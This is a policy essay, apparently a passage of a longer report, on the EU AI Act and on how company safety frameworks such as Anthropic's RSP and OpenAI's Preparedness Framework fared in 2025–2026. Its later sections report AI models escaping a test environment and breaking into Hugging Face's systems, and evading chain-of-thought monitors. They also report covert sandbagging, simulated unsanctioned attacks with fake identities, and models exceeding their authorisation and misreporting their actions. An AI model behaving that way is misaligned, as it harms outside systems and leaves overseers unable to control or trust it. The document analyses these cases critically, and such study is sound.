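These decisions did affect deployment, and the changes to ChatGPT gave users something they hadn't had before. But the effects shouldn't be attributed to the AI Act, because its duties for general-purpose models hadn't begun when the companies and regulators made the decisions. Companies do sometimes act before a law applies, as the pulp mills did, but here both the companies and the regulators cited laws already in force.

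The high-risk tier has had even less chance to stop anything. Its duties for the uses in Annex III were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus came into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), and postponed them by 16 months. It also delayed the duties for AI in regulated products by a year, to August 2028.

The European Parliament had approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records. Michael McNamara, one of the members who steered it through, said in Parliament's *AI Act* that it gave companies legal certainty while preserving the Act's structure. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) presented it as part of an effort to make Europe more competitive.

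There was a fair case for waiting, because companies can't follow an unfinished standard. But the delay benefited companies that hadn't prepared, and those that had spent money to be ready for August 2026 gained little from it. Job applicants also have to wait longer for the protections, although privacy and discrimination law still apply to them.

The rules for existing products may weaken the start date further. If a company has lawfully put even one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the duties begin, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. So a vendor that launches its CV ranker in November 2027 could sell it to new customers for years. Redesigning the ranker to reduce bias might bring it under the full set of duties, which gives the vendor a reason to leave a flawed product unchanged. Software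 companies change their products often, so many will probably lose the exemption fairly soon. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

The Omnibus that delayed these duties also added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material and on "nudification" apps, which make realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) traces the ban to worldwide anger over such images from Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI.

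Under the ban, a company may not sell an app whose purpose is to make these images, or a general image generator that foreseeably and repeatedly produces them without "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union explain that safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. As the best companies improve their filters, the others should have to improve theirs too, so this minimum is less likely than a fixed standard to become a ceiling.

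The Act's ban on use has a large gap because its definition of a deployer excludes people acting in a purely personal capacity. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate may be committing a crime under national law but isn't breaking the AI Act, so the prohibition has to work mainly by removing the apps and forcing the makers of general image tools to add filters.

It began to apply on 2 December 2026, too recently to know how many apps have left the European market. Musk's companies had already limited Grok's editing of pictures of real people in January 2026, after regulators in several countries threatened or opened investigations. The Commission opened its own investigation that month under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

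## Capability thresholds written by AI companies, from 2023

The EU's test measures the compute used to train a model. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy based on what a model can do. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. By March 2026 twelve companies had such a framework, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund on the blog of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation.

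### How an if-then commitment works

If a model reaches a named capability, the company must have named safeguards in place before it goes further. For biological weapons, Anthropic's early policy worked roughly like this:

1. Anthropic tests the model during and after training.
2. It compares the results with a threshold, such as the ability to give significant help to someone with a basic science degree who wants to make a biological weapon.
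3. If the model has reached the threshold, Anthropic applies a stricter set of safeguards. Some of them block dangerous requests, and others make it harder to steal the model's weights, the trained parameters that anyone would need to run a copy.
4. If the safeguards aren't ready, Anthropic holds the model back or pauses training until they are.

Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 covered more dangerous ones. Anthropic also promised to meet the standards for ASL-4 and above, but left them largely undefined because, it later explained, it couldn't yet tell which safeguards such models would need.

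The first version also had a margin for error. Anthropic planned to test its models each time their effective compute (training compute, adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold. The tests had to give a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the threshold, so that no model could pass it between two tests.

On the scale of care used earlier, an if-then commitment is a minimum that rises as models improve. A company can meet it easily for years and then suddenly have to do much more.

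Holden Karnofsky worked on the idea with METR in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the policy's later rewrite. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He hoped that companies would work hard on safeguards to avoid the embarrassment of missing a public target, that regulators could later adopt what worked, and that testing would bring people closer to agreement about the risks.

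Karnofsky thinks the first hope partly came true. Blocking attempts to trick a model into helping with weapons required work from many departments with other priorities, and the policy made this an official company goal. He believes Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection without something like the policy, though he isn't sure the result was worth the effort. This is an insider's judgement, but it matches what practitioners told Madaio and colleagues about fairness work, which tended to happen only once it became somebody's official task.

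OpenAI's Preparedness Framework began with four risk levels, which OpenAI cut to two, High and Critical, in April 2025. A model is High if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, for instance by helping a novice produce a known biological weapon. It is Critical if it could open new routes, such as by helping an expert create a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI promised to have safeguards in place before releasing a High model. A Critical model also needed safeguards during development, but OpenAI had not yet worked out which would be enough, so it promised to halt development at that level until it had.

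Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, for much the same dangers. When a model comes close to one, DeepMind draws up a response plan for it. In all three frameworks, the company chooses the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether the model has passed.

### How companies kept earlier promises

In July 2023, two months before Anthropic published its policy, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024.

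The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for the leading developers, took the top six places. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, which is also a central part of ASL-3. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have taken action, because the researchers counted only what each company had published about itself, and companies have good reasons not to describe their defences against theft. Several of the 11 also develop few models of their own, so they had less to protect. A high score is ambiguous too, because a company could earn points for work it would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they changed because of a commitment, which is the information most needed to judge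 these promises.

The July commitments were also loosely worded. They applied only to models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, such as GPT-4, so a company could argue that a new model slightly weaker than GPT-4 was exempt. In September the White House changed the comparison to each company's own best model.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 came much closer to the if-then design. Companies agreed to publish frameworks with risk thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. Twenty companies eventually signed. If only twelve companies had a framework by March 2026, more than a year after the deadline, at least eight signatories had not kept the promise that was easiest to check.

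In 2025 Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 52%. The study scored documents, so a company with a thin framework might still test its models carefully. But the frameworks were particularly weak on when a company would stop, which is the part that would constrain it.

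### Nine versions in three years

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times. Anthropic's policy page, updated on 2 December 2026, still gave version 3.4 as the current one.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First thresholds and safety levels |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Replaced fixed tests with a general argument that a model is far enough from a threshold; added a threshold for AI research |
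| 2.1 | March 2025 | Split the AI research threshold in two; added one for help to state weapons programmes |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Removed sophisticated insiders from the people ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Dropped the implied promise to pause; added Risk Reports and a roadmap |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | Redefined the AI research threshold twice; gave an oversight trust more say over outside reviews |

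Some of the earlier changes relaxed rules that Anthropic had found hard to follow. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late. The new version extended the interval between tests from three months to six, because the old schedule had led to rushed work. Anthropic also admitted that some tests hadn't been designed to establish the sixfold margin, and the new version no longer required one. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had made its models much less safe.

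In May 2025, Anthropic loosened its ASL-3 security standard eight days before first putting ASL-3 into effect. Safeguards no longer had to stop skilled employees from stealing the model weights, and the standard already excluded employees recruited by a foreign state. Anthropic argued that so few employees could steal a model that they barely affected the risk it was worried about, which was large numbers of people getting help with weapons. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic will have trouble persuading outsiders that the standard forced it to do anything when it changed the standard about a week before having to meet it.

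The frameworks also had clauses about competitors. The first version of Anthropic's framework let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", when a reckless "bad actor" was close to causing a catastrophe. The much broader second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, though Anthropic would then also press the US government to act.

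OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. Under it, OpenAI might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to publicly acknowledge the change and satisfy itself that the change didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.

These clauses turn a fixed minimum into one that depends on the least careful serious competitor. A company that promised level 8 on the scale of care may move towards a rival's level 3, and other companies with the same clause may then follow. The clauses don't require this, and a company might be right that its own restraint would achieve little. But they would release a company from its promise when competition is strong, which is when the promise is hardest to keep.

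### What version 3.0 changed

Before February 2026, Anthropic presented its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) no longer includes this promise. It instead lists what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do, and what it thinks the whole industry should do.

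| If AI can... | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert teams make new weapons far worse than past catastrophes | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses; advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security against state hackers |
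| Sabotage important work, such as the training of its successors | Report on the models' abilities, monitoring and risk | Make a strong argument that the AI won't do it |
| Greatly speed up AI research | Pursue ambitious security research; log and analyse all critical development work; publish reports with outside review | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed users, the company's own chief executive and the AI itself |

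The first row is close to a binding minimum, since Anthropic must keep its existing expensive protections. In the lower rows, the columns differ widely. Most of Anthropic's own plans there involve research or publishing information, all of which it could do without showing that the model is safe.

The policy has two new kinds of document. One is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. It covers the company's public models and the more dangerous of its internal models, and explains why Anthropic thinks going ahead is justified. The chief executive and another company official approve the report. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals posing similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold Anthropic to its mission, must also approve the report.

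Outside review was required only if a report covered a model past the AI research threshold and Anthropic had removed information that a safety researcher would consider important. Anthropic's leaders decide whether both conditions are met. In April 2026, version 3.2 let the trust request a review and approve the reviewers, which makes outside review less of a formality.

Employees were another check, because all staff with ordinary clearance would see the full report and could object if the public version omitted too much. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) guarantees the full text to only 200 employees, and the rest may see a version with a few passages removed. Anthropic says it needs to guard its secrets more closely as it grows.

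The second document is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic says are not hard commitments. One goal was to build a method for finding weaknesses in its weapons filters that worked at least as well as all the outsiders it rewards through its bug bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records this as complete on 6 October, almost three months early, after a comparison with bounties that ran from April to September. This was a real research result with a clear test, although Anthropic graded itself. Another goal was only to launch some ambitious security projects, and Anthropic reported that it had done so within six weeks of publishing the new policy.

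Anthropic still promises to delay a model that passes the AI research threshold if the company has a clear lead over everyone else, or if all its serious competitors have strong safety measures and it doesn't. Neither condition holds in a close race with a careless competitor, which is the situation Anthropic says it expects.

### Why Anthropic said it had to change

Anthropic gave three main reasons. One was that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still unclear. By the time such a trial finishes, more powerful models are available. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but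 an unclear result doesn't persuade them.

No government had required the stronger safeguards that Anthropic had in mind for ASL-4 and above. Some had passed laws that require companies to publish safety frameworks, and Anthropic now writes a separate document to comply with them.

Finally, a single company might be unable to supply those safeguards. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which described the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose.

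Karnofsky's fourth reason is the pressure that the old policy created. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic to slow down or stop, with little obvious benefit to the public, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he didn't want its staff to keep judging models under that pressure.

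A simple decision rule shows the problem. Suppose that a company thinks there is a probability *p* that its model has crossed a threshold. Declaring it costs the company *C*, and failing to declare a real crossing would cost it *L*, in lawsuits, lost reputation or whatever else its leaders care about. A self-interested company declares only if

*p* × *L* > *C*

If *L* is 100 and the required safeguard is a filter that costs 10, the company declares that a model has crossed the threshold once it thinks this is more than 10% likely. If the requirement is a long pause that costs 80, the company waits until it is more than 80% sure. It may never be that sure if the evidence is as ambiguous as Anthropic describes. So when a company judges its own models, stricter requirements can lead to fewer declarations.

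A company that must declare when its own model has crossed a threshold may be tempted not to if the consequence is strict. It can reduce that temptation by making the consequence less strict, as Anthropic did, or by letting an outsider decide. Letting an outsider decide would remove most of the temptation while keeping the consequence strict. Anthropic says in its policy that regulation by third parties would probably be best, but version 3.0 didn't give any outsider the power to decide that a threshold had been crossed.

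Events in late 2026 offer a partial test. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the AI research threshold in July. Five days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) quotes the filing and notes that Anthropic didn't think its newest released model met the threshold by itself.

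This fits Karnofsky's argument, since Anthropic made the declaration once doing so no longer implied a pause. But Anthropic might also have made it because METR had just published its doubts, or because a company selling shares can get into legal trouble for hiding a known risk.

Anthropic also changed its first threshold for AI research. Until February 2026, it was a model that could fully do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Version 3.0 of its policy replaced this with a model that could fit two years of AI progress into one. By July, the threshold would be met if the models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if overall progress doubled, plausibly in large part because of AI.

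Doubling the pace of progress is a high bar. In Anthropic's example, compute and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Meeting the threshold would take two such years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If progress without AI would have slowed to threefold a year and AI restored it to ninefold, AI would have doubled the pace (3 × 3 = 9), but the threshold would not be met because progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic chose this definition deliberately, because it wants to detect runaway acceleration rather than steady progress. It also concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

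### The charge of a broken promise

Critics accused Anthropic of breaking its word. One recalls more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees described the policy as binding and invited people to hold the company to account. Others say people took jobs at Anthropic partly because of the promise to pause. The critics don't accept that calling the policy a "living document" justifies the change, because they had expected Anthropic to adjust the safeguards as it learned more, not to drop its promise to pause if it lacked them.

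Karnofsky replies that the policy always allowed revisions and always included the clauses about competitors. He accepts that it was easy to get the impression of a firm promise and that "Anthropic is responsible for that", but says he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom. He works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, so he isn't a neutral judge.

The critics are mostly right about this. A footnote doesn't cancel the plain meaning of a public commitment, particularly if employees were repeating that meaning to people who asked. Anthropic had also agreed, in the Seoul commitments, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it couldn't keep below its thresholds. But whether Anthropic should have kept the promise it broke is a separate question, since the promise may have been a bad one.

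Williams and Freund started out fairly negative and became more positive. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding anything in return. A report in which Anthropic admits to high risk and then justifies the release won't have the same effect as a pause, which would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously. They also point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

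They still prefer the new policy to the realistic alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which they already thought unlikely. It could have kept the promise and then used the competitor clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. Karnofsky doubts that any leading company would slow down significantly because of a policy like this.

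Their comparison is sensible but leaves out some intermediate options, as they partly acknowledge. They suggest Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or required board approval to release models above a certain capability. Neither commitment would have put it behind its competitors.

### Was the minimum lowered because it would have bound?

Anthropic shows little sign of a ceiling effect. It kept its ASL-3 protections, and it now promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguard when that safeguard is better and Anthropic could adopt it at similar cost.

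Karnofsky's account of security comes closest to describing a ceiling effect. The policy emphasised the theft of model weights, so Anthropic put a lot of work into a few measures against it, such as limits on how fast data can leave its systems. He worries that the company neglected duller improvements that would have protected it against many kinds of attack. Some ethics staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had a similar complaint about legal compliance. In both cases the named requirement may have displaced other work, without necessarily reducing the total amount of work.

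There is much stronger evidence that Anthropic lowered a minimum because that minimum was about to constrain the company, and most of it comes from Karnofsky. He writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years, and that he saw no plausible way to have the required safeguards ready by then without something like a pause. Anthropic removed the requirement before it had to decide whether to pause.

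The change may also have been an honest correction. Anthropic published its reasons, kept the old versions online and acted before it crossed the higher thresholds, when it could have waited and quietly used the competitor clause. The tests are ambiguous, and state hackers are hard to stop. But a company that wanted only to correct a mistake would have replaced the pause with the strongest promises it could keep, and the suggestions from Williams and Freund show that Anthropic could have promised more.

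Although Anthropic dropped the promise, it has stated in its policy since April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. By July it had added that it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable but wants laws that limit how fast AI can improve itself. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic is also delaying the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

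The waiting period avoids ambiguous thresholds because nobody has to decide how dangerous the model is before the period begins. It is also very short. The law Amodei proposes would require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer inadequate. He supposes that AI might need six more generations to reach extremely dangerous abilities, which he considers optimistic. Over those six generations, Anthropic's rule would add at most 84 days, and the proposed law would add 360 to 540.

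## What happened when companies reached their thresholds, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic's policy had been in force for 20 months when the company first applied its stricter safeguards, in May 2025. OpenAI first rated a model at the top level of its framework in the summer of 2026, weeks after other OpenAI models had broken into another company's systems during a test. In the best-documented cases, the outcomes ranged from no known delay to the cancellation of one version of a model, and written thresholds only partly explain them.

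### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards in place. The company could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, though it hadn't confirmed this.

In one of Anthropic's tests, participants drafted plans for obtaining a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. Participants with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, averaged 42%, and Anthropic left that model at ASL-2.

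The most visible safeguard was a set of filters that blocked conversations about making such weapons. An early research version added about 24% to the computing needed to run a model, though Anthropic later built filters that needed less. Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security measures to make the model's weights harder to steal.

Anthropic didn't announce any resulting delay to Opus 4. The safeguards are still in place, and the company has since applied them to its leading models.

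The rule is the best explanation for these safeguards. No accident had forced Anthropic to act, and Karnofsky gives the policy much of the credit. But the rule was fairly easy to obey, because Anthropic had time to prepare and had relaxed the security standard eight days earlier. It could therefore meet the condition and still launch the product.

OpenAI also added safeguards and went ahead with releases at its High level. It first treated a product as High for biology in July 2025 and a model as High for cyber attacks in February 2026.

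### The Hugging Face incident, July 2026

During internal testing in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and several other organisations. At Hugging Face they reached some internal data and private code. In *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, Sabin (2026) reports that OpenAI mainly blamed a research model that it used only internally. GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's leading commercial model, also played a part.

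A condition on release could not have stopped this, because OpenAI was testing the models, not releasing them. The company had safeguards for customers' use but wasn't using them in the test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company later concluded from its own tests that these safeguards would have prevented the incident. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the model that escaped had run without monitoring because the company underestimated the model's capabilities, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

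OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development, but mainly for models at the Critical level. The company had not yet rated any model Critical, and had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, some safety experts thought the incident showed that OpenAI's models had already reached the Critical level. If they were right, the rule covered this danger but OpenAI applied it too late. If OpenAI's ratings were correct, the rule had a gap, because a model below the Critical level could do serious damage before anyone outside the company had used it.

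In late May, OpenAI noticed models escaping their test environment and let the evaluation continue, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, and the staff on duty decided they didn't need to stop the test. OpenAI later conceded that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

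Months before the incident, two employees had also told executives by email that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the company added no security measures. The New York Times saw the messages, and its account appears in Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The two employees spoke anonymously, but their story closely resembles those of the ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed.

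OpenAI has since changed how it responds to alerts. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of an important security boundary and the staff on call can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the work. Previously, work continued unless someone made the case for stopping.

### Why OpenAI paused work on Astra

Astra, a more capable model that OpenAI was preparing for release, was not involved in the Hugging Face incident. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical for cyber attacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

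OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that Astra might be Critical, and paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter security rules |
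| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, and kept its largest planned training run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical, and judged its safeguards good enough for release |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning for the latest models OpenAI meant to release. In this stage of training, a model tries tasks and gets rewards for good results. Smaller-scale training and evaluations continued afterwards under stricter controls, and in September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, calls the pause the first time OpenAI had halted any AI development over safety concerns.

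OpenAI also began to monitor far more of its models' activity. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored (inference is the computation a model does when it runs). If half of a company's computing is monitored inference, monitoring it takes compute equal to about 10% of the total, so The Next Web overstated the amount when it called it "a fifth of the machine".

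OpenAI's explanations for the two-week pause are not quite consistent. In August it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Forlini. On 1 September it wrote that it had paused the training after the incident to strengthen its training infrastructure. The later account is more convincing because it fits the order of events in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which says the company brought in strict controls after the incident and determined "soon after" that Astra might be Critical. If the pause began in late July, it was over or nearly over when OpenAI reached that conclusion.

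The rule better explains the restrictions on Astra itself. OpenAI announced them within a day of its finding, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as a requirement of the framework.

The incident probably made OpenAI apply the rule more strictly than it would have otherwise. Executives had set aside a warning about monitoring because of the release schedule, and a few months later the company made monitoring compulsory at considerable cost. Astra's abilities can't fully explain the change, because OpenAI now also monitors the training and testing of tool-using models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated only High. Before the incident, that rating hadn't led OpenAI to monitor all such work.

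The effect of public pressure is hard to separate from that of the incident that caused it. Fortune (2026) reported that by 24 July AI executives were demanding that OpenAI explain the incident. The company promised to publish a review. Safety experts signed a public letter urging countries to coordinate the pace of development. Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents, and Alabama's sent a subpoena. This pressure probably affected how much OpenAI published, and its talk of "pacing" echoed the letter. The pressure is less likely to have determined which training runs the engineers stopped.

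OpenAI also had commercial reasons to pause and to keep the pause short. The company was considering a stock market listing, so a second break-in could have been very expensive, and so could a long pause that made it lose its place among the leading developers. Forlini cites outside experts who estimated that OpenAI spent $4 million to $15 million on computing just to investigate the incident.

OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the announcement about it. The exact length of the delay is unclear because the date on which OpenAI would otherwise have released the model isn't public. Still, this is one of the clearest cases of a framework affecting deployment. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests it may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

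The halt was only partial, however. OpenAI had promised to stop developing a Critical model until it had worked out which safeguards would be enough. It defined those safeguards in the same weeks and let work continue where they were in place. Some improvisation was unavoidable with the first Critical model, but OpenAI set the standard when it already knew which product had to meet it.

OpenAI also began to rewrite the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The Next Web reports that in July the company had dissolved the team responsible for the framework and described the move as streamlining.

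### What OpenAI offered as grounds for releasing Astra

In expert tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. By September, OpenAI was not arguing that the model was less dangerous than it had looked, and based its case for release entirely on safeguards that, in its judgement, "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

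Some safeguards were meant to stop people from misusing the model. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably, added filters, and treated suspicious accounts more strictly. At first, it gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber functions. On a set of prompts designed to trick a model into helping with cyber attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

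That is a big improvement, but a determined attacker can try more than once. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success and nothing else got in the way, an attacker would have better than even odds by the second attempt against Sol and by the eighth against Astra:

1 − 0.59² ≈ 65%

1 − 0.915⁸ ≈ 51%

The filters and account checks are supposed to catch what the model doesn't refuse, so the true odds should be lower. The calculation shows how much the case for release depends on those safeguards.

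The remaining safeguards were meant to stop Astra from acting on its own. OpenAI set up tests, informed by the Hugging Face incident, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI also monitored customers' use with a system that could stop a task if the model seemed to be doing something unauthorised.

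There were good reasons to doubt this evidence. OpenAI disclosed on release day that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Much of the monitoring relies on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works, and Astra had more control over what it wrote there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. It could also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. If the model sandbagged covertly, OpenAI wrote, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Transformer, a news site about AI policy, highlighted that line and a warning from an OpenAI monitoring researcher who feared it was already happening.

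Six days after the release, OpenAI amended the system card to explain how its tests related to the model's training, and added that finding no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable.

The UK's AI Security Institute then found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). For example, it created fake identities to deceive software developers. Astra often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently in real use, but the same doubt applies to OpenAI's more favourable tests.

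This case shows how much discretion the word "sufficiently" leaves OpenAI. The company wrote the test, ran it and judged the result, and the outside finding was published 25 days after the product's release. None of this shows that OpenAI should have withheld Astra. The safeguards were much stronger than those it had in the spring, and the staged release limited some of the risk by giving the model to selected organisations first and to paying ChatGPT users within days.

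### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

On 28 September, the day the UK institute published its findings, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to a quote in Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). OpenAI had planned to add it to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October, and expected it to handle more complex tasks with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026).

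The problem was that the model had behaved worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, according to Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's work on safety systems (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One measured whether the model stayed within what it was authorised to do, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. A model that oversteps its instructions and then misreports its actions is particularly hard to supervise.

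A written threshold probably wasn't the reason OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1. The company's published thresholds concern abilities, such as helping to make weapons or attacking computers, and no one suggested that GPT-6.1 had crossed a new one. The nearest written rule requires OpenAI to guard against unauthorised actions by Critical models, as well as misuse of them. GPT-6.1 was presumably Critical too, so worse behaviour could have left its safeguards short of that requirement. But OpenAI explained its decision by comparing the model with the previous version, not by citing a threshold. The decision looks like a judgement by senior staff, under the stricter approach to alignment announced in August.

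That is partly encouraging, since a company that followed only its list of dangerous abilities might have released the model. But a judgement is easier to change than a published rule, and outsiders can't easily check whether the company applies it consistently. "No worse than the last model" is also an unreliable standard. GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, was itself worse than earlier OpenAI models on the UK institute's measure.

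The decision hurt OpenAI, which held its annual developer conference the next day without the new model. Some users said they would switch to Anthropic. Jackson considers the theory that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to impress investors, but notes that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

A purely commercial explanation is still possible. Customers don't want software that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did, so GPT-6.1 may have been a worse product for them. Ethics staff at other companies found it easiest to get attention for problems of this kind. OpenAI could also sell GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

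The timing suggests that public pressure contributed too. Days earlier, reports had appeared that OpenAI's agents had accessed Australian government medical data and that the company hadn't told officials for weeks. If GPT-6.1 had caused another incident after failing OpenAI's own tests, the company would have had no defence. The test results are the most direct explanation, but a company under less scrutiny might have interpreted them more leniently.

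OpenAI never released GPT-6.1. It said it would build later versions on the same base model while it worked on the failings, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, less than two months after the planned date for GPT-6.1. Stopping a release is the strongest kind of deployment effect, but in this case it only briefly delayed OpenAI's product line.

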